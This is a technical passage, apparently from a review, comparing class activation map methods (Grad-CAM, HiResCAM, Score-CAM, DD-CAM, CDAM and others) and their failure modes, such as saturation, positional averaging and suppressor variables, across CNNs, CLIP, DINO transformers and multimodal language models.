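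Removing the shared regions worsens the results on some standard tests. When Chowdhury and colleagues multiplied ImageNet pictures by the heatmap, so that only highlighted regions remained, the predicted class lost 17.5% of its probability with CAPE and 12.6% with CAM. When they removed the highlighted regions instead, it lost 59.7% with CAPE and 49.2% with CAM, which favours CAPE. A region that separates a husky from a malamute can be necessary for the prediction without being enough to produce it. Their variant μ-CAPE restores the shared regions, but its values no longer add up to the probability.

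When Chowdhury and colleagues fitted CAPE's new layer to an existing classifier, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4% on ImageNet and from 83.3% to 82.1% on CUB. The new layer and the original one also disagreed on a noticeable share of predictions, so they warn against using CAPE to explain the original classifier. For a model already in use, a score difference is safer because it doesn't change the model.

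### Two classes, and training on the difference

With only two classes, the choice of score hardly matters. The probability of class a is 1/(1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b))), which depends only on the score difference. If the two weight vectors also sum to zero, then w_b = −w_a, so the difference map is twice the class map for a, and the positive regions of the two class maps cannot overlap.

The third dataset in the CAPE study fits this prediction. It contains images of white blood cells from healthy people and from patients with a type of leukaemia, and the overlap between the CAMs for the two classes was 0.1%. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to classifiers with few classes, which they say tend to discard features that don't discriminate. The cancelling weights would produce the same result and are a simpler explanation.

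The equality can fail when training includes a penalty on the heatmap. In saliency-guided training, people mark the important regions of each training image, and the training loss includes the mismatch between their marks and the model's CAM. A penalty on the correct class's map changes that class's weights without making the opposite change to the other class's weights, so their sum can drift away from zero. A penalty on the difference map does not have this effect.

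Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, tested the difference between classes on three two-class tasks. They subtracted the wrong class's map from the correct class's map before rescaling, and trained the model so that the result matched the human marks. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

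| Task | Penalty on the correct class's map | Penalty on the difference map |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 |
| Fake irises shown to a scanner | 0.786 | 0.770 |
| Computer-generated faces | 0.602 | 0.651 |

Training on the difference map helped only on generated faces, where most test images came from generators absent from the training data, and the result there was still weak. The small loss on irises is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.09). A variant that trained the wrong class's map to be the inverse of the correct class's map scored slightly above the baseline on irises (0.790) and faces (0.609), but it also scored below the baseline on X-rays (0.855). A difference map describes more accurately what separates two classes, but these results give little reason to expect that training on it will reliably produce a better classifier.

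## Where gradient weights mislead

A gradient describes how a very small change in the features would affect the score. Even when the user has chosen the right score to explain, the gradient may not show why the score is what it is, though people often read it that way. How much this matters depends on the network, the layer and the reader's question.

### Atypical examples

Li and colleagues motivate DiffCAM with a sketch of a model that uses a student's earlier writing and reading scores to predict whether the student will pass a language test. The sketch has no numbers, so suppose the model predicts a pass when 2 × writing + reading exceeds 180. A student with 70 in writing and 30 in reading gets 170, so the model predicts a fail. The students who pass average 70 in both subjects, which gives 210.

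The gradient of this total is (2, 1), so writing appears twice as important as reading. But the student writes as well as the average passing student and differs only in reading. Li and colleagues conclude that reading is the better explanation, since the student would pass if they read as well as the Pass group. With these numbers that is correct, because 2×70 + 70 = 210.

The gradient is also correct, but it measures something different, namely how much the score changes with each extra point in a subject. The shortest route to the boundary adds 4 points in writing and 2 in reading, a distance of about 4.5. Improving writing alone would take 5 points, and reading alone would take 10. If a point is equally hard to gain in either subject, a student preparing for a second attempt should practise writing. The gradient does not compare the student with others. In this linear model, it is (2,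 1) for everyone, whether they pass or fail.

The same classifier can supply that comparison. Multiply each part of the gradient by the student's difference from the Pass average:

- writing: 2 × (70 − 70) = 0
- reading: 1 × (30 − 70) = −40

The sum is −40, the gap between 170 and 210, and all of it comes from reading. Draelos and Carin make a similar distinction for regression models: the coefficients explain the model as a whole, while the coefficients multiplied by the inputs explain one prediction. Integrated gradients extends the idea to curved functions. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse this method, among others, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. With the Pass average as the baseline, it also gives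 0 and −40. The student example therefore counts against using gradients alone, not against every use of the classifier. DiffCAM instead computes its weights from reference examples.

A CAM adds to the gradient by multiplying each channel weight by a feature map, but this amounts to a comparison with zero activation, which rarely represents a typical image. If the two exam scores were channels, writing would contribute 140 to the Pass map and reading 30. The Fail map would have the opposite signs, so ReLU would leave it blank. The student fails because something is missing, and a class map can't highlight an absent feature. Similarly, if a classifier picks the wrong bird species because a leaf covers the wing mark, the wing-mark channel is close to zero there and adds almost nothing to any map.

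### Scores that have levelled off

A gradient is zero wherever the score is flat, even if the features are what raised the score to that level. This problem is called saturation. Take three channels with means x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the score

s = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.1 x₃

A network can produce this minimum with a single ReLU, because min(u, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − u). When all three means are 1, the score is 1.1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the limit of 1, so a small change in either channel doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0.1), and Grad-CAM would build its whole map from the third channel, which supplied only 9% of the score.

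Integrated gradients recovers the missing channels. On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the sum x₁ + x₂ is below the limit for the first half and above it for the second, so the average gradient for each of these two channels is 0.5. The three contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1.

Eshghi and colleagues list saturation among the recurring weaknesses of gradient-based maps. But saturation cannot affect a class score at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because the score is linear in that layer's channel means. It can occur when nonlinear layers lie between the feature maps and the score, as in VGG-16, or when the user picks an earlier layer of any network.

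Saturation does less damage when it affects all channels equally. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses a classifier whose output is tanh(f/τ), which flattens towards −1 and 1. Its gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by (1/τ) sech²(f/τ). With τ = 0.1, this factor is 10 at the decision boundary, where f = 0, but falls to 0.71 at f = 0.2 and 0.0018 at f = 0.5. Because the factor is the same for every feature, rescaling restores the pattern unless rounding has already destroyed it. The same is true for maps of the softmax probability. In the three-channel example, rescaling cannot restore the pattern because two channels have disappeared while one remains.

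### Averaging over positions

If the network treats positions differently, Grad-CAM's average gradient can be wrong at every position. For example, a single feature map might have two cells, both with an activation of 3, and a gradient of 2 in the left cell and −2 in the right. The average gradient is 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. But if the score is a weighted sum of the cells, the left cell adds 6 to the score and the right cell subtracts 6.

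Now suppose the gradient is 2 on the left and 0 on the right. The average is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 3. The map highlights the right cell even though it has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM leaves out the averaging step and multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell:

M(i, j) = Σₖ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

For the two examples, this gives (6, −6) and (6, 0).

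The method comes with a guarantee when one fully connected layer directly follows the last convolutional layer. The score is then

s = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + bias

and the gradient in each cell is simply wₖ(i, j). Each cell of the HiResCAM map is therefore exactly the amount that this position added to the score, and the cells sum to the score minus the bias. This is the decomposition behind the original CAM, extended to weights that vary with position. On an ordinary ResNet, where CAM and Grad-CAM coincide, HiResCAM gives the same picture too, so there is nothing to gain by switching.

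HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold at earlier layers or in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, which has three. Draelos and Carin write that, to their knowledge, no gradient-based method offers a class-specific guarantee for every network and layer. One reason is saturation, which in the three-channel example would also make HiResCAM multiply two of the channels by a gradient of zero and omit them.

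To measure the effect of averaging, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, and applied them to PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of objects from 20 classes. On the ResNet version, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The distance for HiResCAM was necessarily zero, because HiResCAM computes the true contributions in such a network.

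Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the objects slightly better. On the ResNet version, its overlap with the human outlines was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid online workers. For dogs, 71% of answers rated the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger, and 14% rated the HiResCAM highlight as bigger. In most classes, the workers also found Grad-CAM more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread the highlight over more of the object than the classifier used, so the map looks more convincing but describes the model less accurately.

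In medical images, Grad-CAM's highlighting can spread beyond the regions a model used and wrongly suggest that the model relies on irrelevant anatomy. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and body wall for predictions of lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM, applied to the same model and scans, highlights the lungs. These are selected examples, so they show that the error can happen but not how often it does.

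Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which part of the image cannot affect the network's output. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom 9 rows of its 14 by 14 feature maps to the next layer. The cells in the remaining rows respond to wide areas of the image, so this excluded only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image. The network still put the right class in its top five 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the zeroed weights.

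The researchers then made 100 composite pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. They also generated 100 natural-looking pictures of one animal on top of another. They treated each map as a vector of pixel values and divided the length of its invisible part by the length of the whole map. On the composites, the ratio was 22.7% for Grad-CAM and 0% for HiResCAM. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM's maps were concentrated in the visible part, but they still highlighted pixels that could not have affected the prediction. The generated pictures gave nearly the same results.

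HiResCAM erred in the other direction, leaving the bottom 61% of the picture blank although only the bottom 24% was invisible to the model. The pixels in between did influence the score, through cells higher up in the grid. The guarantee applies to cells of the feature maps, and enlarging the grid to the size of the image does not trace each cell back to all the pixels that affected it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image contains any activity, including the ignored half. With random weights, the sum at any position is equally likely to be positive or negative, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The trained network is therefore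 stronger evidence, but even there the failure requires weights that differ by position, which the pooling in a ResNet rules out at the last layer.

### Suppressor variables

Even an exact account of a linear classifier can mislead readers about the data. Suppose a feature x₁ contains a class signal z, which is 1 or −1, plus some noise, and x₂ contains only the same noise:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = noise

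Suppose x₁ is a class signal of +1 or −1 plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. If the noise is 3, then x₁ is 4 for one class and 2 for the other, while x₂ is 3 for both. A classifier can recover the signal perfectly by computing x₁ − x₂, so its weights are (1, −1). These weights make the two features look equally important, although x₂ on its own reveals nothing about the class. It is a suppressor variable, useful only because it cancels the noise in x₁. Haufe and colleagues raised this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain-imaging data.

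Wilming and colleagues worked out a more general case, in which the two features have noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c. The weights of the best possible classifier are in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

If the correlation is 0.9 and s₁ is 2.5 times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.25 times as large as the informative feature's. Keeping only the features with the largest weights would therefore not remove the suppressor.

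The effect on a heatmap depends on where the noise is and which class the map explains. Suppose one channel responds to an animal's coat, but bright light also raises its activation. A second channel responds only to the brightness of the background. In a picture of class b, the coat channel is 2 at the animal and the brightness channel is 3 in the background. The classifier scores class b by subtracting the coat channel from the brightness channel, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. Before ReLU, the map for b is −2 at the animal and 3 in the background. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the heatmap highlights only the background, even though the light level is the same for both classes.

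For a picture of the other class, with a coat value of 4 under the same light, the signs reverse. The map then shows the animal, and ReLU hides the suppressor. A CAM can therefore hide the suppressor for one class and show only the suppressor for another. If both channels responded to the noise at the same position, the subtraction would cancel it in the map as well.

Integrated gradients, which compares the input with a baseline, does not solve the problem either. Wilming and colleagues show that it still assigns importance to the suppressor. Their printed formula for the linear case contains squared terms that do not follow from the method's definition. The correct value is the suppressor's weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline, which is also nonzero unless the suppressor equals its baseline value. Wilming and colleagues reach the same conclusion for LIME and SHAP, two widely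 used methods that explain single predictions, and for measures that remove or shuffle one feature at a time. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported that many popular methods perform poorly on synthetic data of this kind.

Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. Wilming and colleagues call these covariances the pattern. In the simple example, the output equals z, which has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). Calculating it requires data as well as the model. The other methods that gave the suppressor zero importance in the 2023 analysis also used the correlations in the data.

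Whether (1, −1) is an error depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class, and the suppressor is not. But the classifier uses it, and changing x₂ alone would change the prediction. An explanation of what the model depends on should therefore include the suppressor, while someone looking for a sign of disease, or checking whether a model has learned a shortcut, needs the pattern or something like it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a protected attribute such as a person's sex. High importance may mean that the model bases its predictions on the attribute or that it is removing the attribute's influence from other features, and a reader cannot tell which from the importance value alone.

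Gjølbye and colleagues extended the pattern to nonlinear models. In their example, two independent signals s₁ and s₂ determine the class by the sign of their product, and a noise term d contaminates both measurements:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 3, its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so x₃, which is pure noise, receives as much weight as x₁. The PatternLocal method fits a simple linear model around the input and measures how each feature varies with that model's output in nearby training examples. This gives x₃ a weight of zero, because its covariance with the output is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so the cancellation is exact only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a simulation, the weight was close to zero. PatternLocal also did better than the other methods on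 synthetic images with known relevant pixels, but it needs representative training data and a way to divide every image into comparable regions.

Later work from the same group suggests that suppression may not be the main cause of misleading highlights in practice. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark partly covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each class, so it could act only as a suppressor. The third had no watermark. The shortcut strongly affected the classifier trained on the first version, whose area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on similar test pictures but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

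The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. All five methods highlighted the watermark whenever a test picture contained one, even for models trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while its relation to the class explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Models trained with evenly distributed watermarks did not stand out from those trained without any, which suggests that suppression was not the main cause.

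None of the five was a CAM method. They work at the level of individual pixels, where sharp edges are prominent, and Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which merges evidence for and against a class, so the size of the effect may differ for CAMs. The warning still applies, since a CAM also multiplies its weights by the strength of the response to the image. A heatmap that highlights a watermark is not enough to show that the model learned a shortcut, and the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is much better evidence.

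### Weights without gradients

Score-CAM, a gradient-free method, enlarges each channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and uses it to mask the image, leaving only the regions where the channel is active. It then runs the masked image through the network. The higher the class score relative to that of a baseline image, the larger the channel's weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a version that turns these scores into weights with a softmax across channels, while Li and colleagues divide each score by the total.

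Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero, runs the remaining layers and records how far the class score falls. The weight is this drop divided by the original score, s. In a network with pooling and one linear layer, removing channel k lowers the score by wₖzₖ, so the weight is wₖzₖ/s rather than wₖ. The method then multiplies this weight by the feature map, which counts the activation twice. For class a in the bird example, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the top row of the map holds 3 and 4. After rescaling, the cell that contains only the body has a brightness of 0.75, compared with 0.60 in the exact decomposition.

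In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) look for a small set of channels that is enough to preserve the prediction. They borrow delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the parts that cause the crash. The method divides the channels into two groups and sets one to zero. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards that group and continues with the rest. If it cannot discard either group, it tries smaller ones. It stops when removing any single remaining channel would change the prediction. The weights are again drops in the class score, calculated only for the channels in the final set, and they sum to 1.

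The table shows the results of these methods on the examples above, before any normalisation. The calculations assume that masking the image with a feature map is equivalent to keeping only that channel, and that the model whose score levels off predicts the class when s exceeds 0.5.

| Method | Student (writing, reading) | Levelled-off score (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Suppressor, class b (animal, background) |
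|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | −1, 1 |
| Score-CAM: score with only this channel | 140, 30 | 1, 1, 0.1 | −2, 3 |
| Ablation-CAM: drop without this channel | 140, 30 | 0, 0, 0.1 | −2, 3 |
| DD-CAM: channels in the final set | none | x₁ or x₂ | background |

Methods that avoid gradients can still fail under saturation. Ablation-CAM, like the gradient, gives x₁ zero weight, because removing x₁ lowers x₁ + x₂ from 2 to 1, which is still enough to reach the limit. Score-CAM handles this case correctly because it tests each channel alone. DD-CAM keeps one of the two redundant channels and discards the other, depending on the order in which it tests them. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal sets can exist and that their method reports just one.

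For the student, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM rank writing first, as the gradient does. Score-CAM measures the score that a channel produces on its own, so it implicitly compares the input with a blank one. Li and colleagues' explanation for the ranking, that Score-CAM also follows the fastest direction to the decision boundary, is therefore not quite right. DD-CAM can discard both exam scores, since a student with zero in each subject would also fail. None of these three methods compares the student with those who passed.

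All three also highlight the background in the suppressor example. On a convolutional network, they still give each feature map one weight for all positions. In the test with the invisible region, the ratio on the composite pictures was 19.9% for Score-CAM and 21.0% for Ablation-CAM, only slightly below Grad-CAM's 22.7%.

Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and DD-CAM require much more computation than Grad-CAM. Score-CAM needs a full forward pass for every channel, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer. Ablation-CAM and DD-CAM can store the feature maps and rerun only the layers after them. With M channels, DD-CAM needs about M tests if the channels contribute independently to the score and up to the order of M² if they interact.

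Khadka and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and eight networks. The table shows the average drop, the fall in the model's confidence when the heatmap replaces the original input (lower is better), with running time relative to Grad-CAM in brackets. The linear-head group contains ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3. Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and use attention layers to pass information between them.

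| Method | Linear head | VGG networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.153 (1×) | 0.191 (1×) | 0.785 (1×) |
| Score-CAM | 0.165 (69×) | 0.168 (110×) | 0.153 (98×) |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.192 (64×) | 0.241 (109×) | 0.562 (167×) |
| DD-CAM | 0.139 (64×) | 0.161 (166×) | 0.083 (47×) |

Grad-CAM did better than Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM on the networks with a linear head, where its weights are exact. On the VGG networks, which have nonlinear layers after the feature maps, Score-CAM did better than Grad-CAM, but Ablation-CAM did not. DD-CAM had the lowest drop in all three groups. On the linear-head networks, its advantage probably comes from leaving out channels that the prediction does not need, since there are no bad gradient weights to avoid.

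On transformers, DD-CAM tests patches instead of channels, so each position gets its own weight. This avoids the averaging problem. However, the method always keeps a summary token, which has already collected information from all the patches by the time the last block begins. A patch that looks unnecessary at that point may therefore have mattered earlier.

DD-CAM also located abnormalities better on 1,000 chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists. Its overlap with the boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.060 for Grad-CAM, 0.059 for Ablation-CAM and 0.055 for Score-CAM. The two older gradient-free methods again had no advantage over Grad-CAM, so the choice of channels seems to matter more than avoiding gradients.

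The guarantee that every remaining channel is necessary does not always hold for the faster version of DD-CAM, which tests each channel only once on networks with a linear head. Suppose three channels contribute 3, 3 and −4 to a class's lead over its only rival, a total of 2. Removing either positive channel makes the lead −1, so the method keeps both. It then removes the negative channel, and the lead rises to 6. Either remaining channel would now be enough on its own, but the method does not test them again. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix this but take more computation.

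The results of these methods also depend on which score they measure. With the earlier shift of 5 in every class's branch weight, removing the branch channel lowers the score for a by 10 out of 18, so Ablation-CAM gives the branch a weight of 0.56, more than any other channel. DD-CAM selects its channels by the predicted class, which the shift cannot change, but it calculates their weights from drops in the class score, which the shift does change. Measuring drops in the difference between two classes' scores would remove the effect of the shift from both methods. Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and DD-CAM would still all need a classifier's output, which a model that produces only an embedding does not have.

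## Explaining a foundation model that has no class score

Some researchers conclude that CAM methods cannot explain a model that has no class scores. In *Feature Activation Map*, Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023) argue that every CAM method depends on a fully connected layer that acts as a classifier. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024) write in *LaFAM* that CAM methods do not apply to self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, because the methods need labels to calculate class scores.

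To support their claim, Liao and colleagues correctly point out that the derivative of the class score contains the classifier's weights. The weights appear there only because Liao and colleagues chose to differentiate a class score. Grad-CAM works with any single number that the network computes from its feature maps in differentiable steps, such as the probability of a caption. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't need the steps to be differentiable.

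### Which number to use

The table lists the main candidates. Here z is the encoder's output embedding, t is a text embedding, r is the embedding of a second image, and z₀ is a copy of z that stays fixed during differentiation.

| Target | Formula | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a text prompt | z·t / (‖z‖ ‖t‖) | CLIP and other models with a text encoder | The map changes with the wording |
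| Score of a classifier trained on top | w·z + bias | An encoder in use for a specific task | The map explains the encoder and the classifier together |
| Score of the words in an answer | Sum of the word scores | Multimodal language models | Some words depend little on the image |
| Similarity to another image | z·r, or the cosine | Image search, nearest-neighbour classification | The map depends on the chosen image |
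| The embedding itself | z·z₀ | An encoder with no particular task | Everything in the embedding counts, relevant or not |

CLIP and multimodal language models therefore have a target, as does any encoder with an added classifier. The claim holds only for a bare encoder such as one trained with DINO or MoCo, two methods that train image encoders without labels. Users can add a target to these encoders too, but their choice changes what the map explains. A map of the similarity to a text shows why the image matches that text, while a map for a new classifier shows why that classifier gave its score. Neither map gives a general account of what the encoder detected in the image.

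### Text prompts and gScoreCAM

CLIP's training pulls the embeddings of images and their captions together, so the cosine similarity between an image and any text can serve as a score. This similarity does not depend on the length of the image embedding z. If z comes from average pooling, the Grad-CAM map therefore has a mean of exactly zero before ReLU, so the regions that pull the embedding towards the text balance the regions that pull it away.

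CLIP's ResNet encoders pool with an attention layer, so the original CAM does not apply to them and the balance need not be exact. Chen, Li and colleagues nevertheless found in *gScoreCAM* that about 47% of Grad-CAM's channel weights on CLIP were negative. The map averaged over 4,000 samples was negative everywhere.

Their own method combines gradients with Score-CAM. The version of CLIP they mainly used has 3,072 feature maps of 12 by 12 cells in its last convolutional layer. For one image and one prompt, gScoreCAM works as follows:

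1. Run the image and the prompt through CLIP and compute Grad-CAM's channel weights for the CLIP score.
2. Keep the 300 channels with the largest weights.
3. Apply Score-CAM to these channels only, using the CLIP score of each masked image as the new channel weight.

The method uses the gradient only to choose which channels to test, so an inaccurate gradient affects the result less than it does in Grad-CAM. A channel whose effect has levelled off can still be left out of the test.

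Score-CAM needs 3,073 forward passes on this network, while gScoreCAM needs 301. On one graphics card, Score-CAM took an average of 55.8 seconds per map, gScoreCAM took 7.4 seconds, and Grad-CAM took 0.2 seconds.

Chen and colleagues argue that selecting channels also removes noise, since CLIP's channels respond to many things in a picture, including written words. Their control experiment suggests that the masking matters more than the selection. When they chose 300 channels at random, 18.6% of the boxes drawn from the maps matched the objects in COCO, a set of everyday scenes, compared with 20.8% when they ranked channels by gradient and 11.6% for Grad-CAM.

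Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a known failure of CLIP. The model correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith with a probability of 85.6%, but when the apple carried a paper label reading "iPod", it assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. The map for "Granny Smith" highlighted the apple, and the map for "iPod" highlighted the label. Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP can tell the two objects apart and that the problem is a test that allows only one answer. The maps support the first conclusion, but they do not explain why "iPod" scored so much higher. Explaining that requires the difference between the two prompts' scores, which Finer-CAM can also use.

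The prompt is part of the explanation and should appear next to the map. Eshghi and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording among the open problems of these methods. Cosine similarity can be computed for any text, so a prompt that names something absent from the picture still produces a map, and rescaling can make that map as bright as any other.

A text component can be added to an encoder that lacks one. *DeViL* (2023) trained a decoder that translates an encoder's features into language, and used it to make heatmaps for arbitrary words. The maps for "cat" and "dog" each highlighted the correct animal, and the map for "animal" highlighted both. Some of the knowledge behind these maps may come from the decoder's language model, so it is hard to tell how much of a map reflects the encoder.

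### Patch tokens in place of feature maps

Most recent foundation models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their later layers. CLIP's ViT-B/32, for example, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches and represents each as a token, a vector of 768 numbers. It adds a class token, which serves as a summary and has no position in the image, so each block outputs a list of 50 tokens.

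Chen and colleagues drop the class token and arrange the other 49 tokens in a 7 by 7 grid. The values of each of the 768 coordinates across this grid then take the place of a feature map. Unlike activations after a ReLU, these values can be negative, so a negative weight multiplied by a negative value can produce a bright cell.

Grad-CAM returns a blank map when applied to the patch tokens that leave the last block. CLIP uses only the class token from that block's output, so changing the patch tokens there cannot change the score, and their gradients are exactly zero. The patch tokens that enter the block do affect the score, because the class token gathers information from them inside the block. Chen and colleagues therefore use the output of the second-to-last block.

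The problem disappears if the classifier averages the patch tokens instead of using the class token. With one linear layer after the average, every patch has the same gradient, and Grad-CAM matches the original CAM, as it does on a ResNet.

Some patch tokens are also misleading in themselves. Earlier work on DINOv2, the successor to DINO, found tokens with unusually large values in areas with little detail, as *DINO-QPM* (2026) recounts. The transformer appears to use these tokens to store information about the whole image. A CAM multiplies its weights by the tokens' values, so it can highlight a patch of empty sky. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such spots in skies and corners.

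The usual remedy is to train the transformer with register tokens, which are extra tokens that have no position in the image and can hold this information. *DINO-QPM* builds an interpretable classifier on DINOv2 and reports a significant benefit from registers. The user has to remove the registers and the class token before rebuilding the grid. Removing the wrong tokens shifts the patches, so the map shows every region in the wrong place.

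DINOv3, the next version, includes register tokens. It also adds a training term called Gram anchoring, which *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes. The Gram matrix contains the similarities between an image's patches. The term keeps this matrix close to the one from earlier in training, when the patch tokens had better local detail. Cleaner patch tokens should also help heatmaps, but the study is about outlining polyps and does not test heatmaps.

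### A classifier on top of the encoder

Adding a classifier is the most common way to use such an encoder. *DINOv3* (2025) keeps its largest, 7-billion-parameter model frozen in most experiments and trains only small models on its output. If one of these small models makes the predictions a user cares about, its score is the right target for the explanation. If somebody trains a small model only to obtain a heatmap, the map depends on the labels they picked.

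Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, designed a method for models with no class score. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen DINO transformer and reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. DINO's attention maps show how much the class token attends to each patch in the last block, and they often outline objects well. But the attention comes from the encoder alone, so an image's map is the same for every class.

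Their method, CDAM, takes the tokens that enter the last attention layer and gives patch i the importance

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × ∂s/∂Tᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is coordinate j of the token and s is the class score. This is the formula of HiResCAM applied to tokens. It avoids Grad-CAM's averaging over positions, which is a poor approximation here because the class token reads different amounts from different patches.

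Brocki and colleagues got far better results when they took the tokens after layer normalisation, which brings every token to a similar scale. This probably also limits the effect of the oversized tokens described above.

In the last block, a patch can influence the class token only in proportion to the attention it receives. CDAM therefore leaves patches that receive no attention blank, even if their content reached other tokens in earlier blocks.

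To test whether the maps depend on the class, Brocki and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that contain several objects. They blurred pixels from most to least important according to one object's map, then in reverse order, and measured the area between the two class-score curves. They repeated this with the map for another object in the same picture and subtracted the second area from the first. The difference is zero for a map that does not depend on the class.

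| Method | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM (averaged over tokens with added noise) | 823 |
| CDAM | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM (averaged along a path from zero) | 708 |
| Integrated gradients | 540 |
| Relevance propagation | 293 |
| Partial layer-wise relevance propagation | 3 |
| Attention map | 0 |

Relevance propagation had the largest area between the curves on random ImageNet pictures, where the test did not compare classes. CDAM's clearest advantage is therefore in separating objects within one picture.

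Brocki and colleagues also fine-tuned a DINO transformer on 854 lung nodules from CT scans, and it distinguished benign from malignant ones with 85% accuracy. The attention maps nearly always fell on the nodule, whatever the diagnosis, while CDAM gave positive and negative values to different parts of the nodule. For a version of the model trained to rate spiculation, the spikes around a nodule that often indicate cancer, CDAM mostly highlighted the spikes. This evidence is a set of example images, without a comparison with radiologists' judgements.

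A more recent medical classifier shows a similar pattern. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) compares several heatmaps for pancreatic cancer. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, gave diffuse maps. Weighting the attention by the gradient of the predicted class made them more compact, especially when the researchers used only the last layer. All the maps highlighted a widened pancreatic duct, an important secondary sign of the disease. The compact maps are easier to read, but the comparison does not establish that they are more faithful to the model.

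The same study tested DINOv2 and DINOv3 on four abdominal trauma tasks, and their areas under the ROC curve differed by at most 0.008. In *RELAX*, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021) warn against inferring from similar performance that a heatmap for one encoder also holds for another, because two encoders can reach similar accuracy with different features.

### The words of an answer

When a multimodal language model answers a question about a picture, it scores every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. The user can make a saliency map by differentiating the score of the token the model chose. As with class scores, a shift shared by all the token scores can distort the map, and subtracting the score of a rival answer removes that shift.

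Most of these models generate text from left to right, but some recent ones start with a masked answer and fill in all the positions over several rounds. Diffusion-CAM adapts Grad-CAM to these diffusion models. It sums the final scores of selected answer tokens and differentiates the sum with respect to the tokens inside the transformer. It does this in a round where all the image tokens are still present, which in LaViDa is only the first. Because image and text share one sequence, the method finds where the image tokens begin, extracts them, arranges them in a grid, and follows the remaining steps of ordinary Grad-CAM.

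Zuo and colleagues then clean the map in four steps:

- The first applies a filter that suppresses extreme values within small neighbourhoods.
- The second smooths the weaker cells and leaves the strongest unchanged.
- The third dims areas below an estimated background level.
- The fourth subtracts outliers and activity linked to repeated words such as "the".

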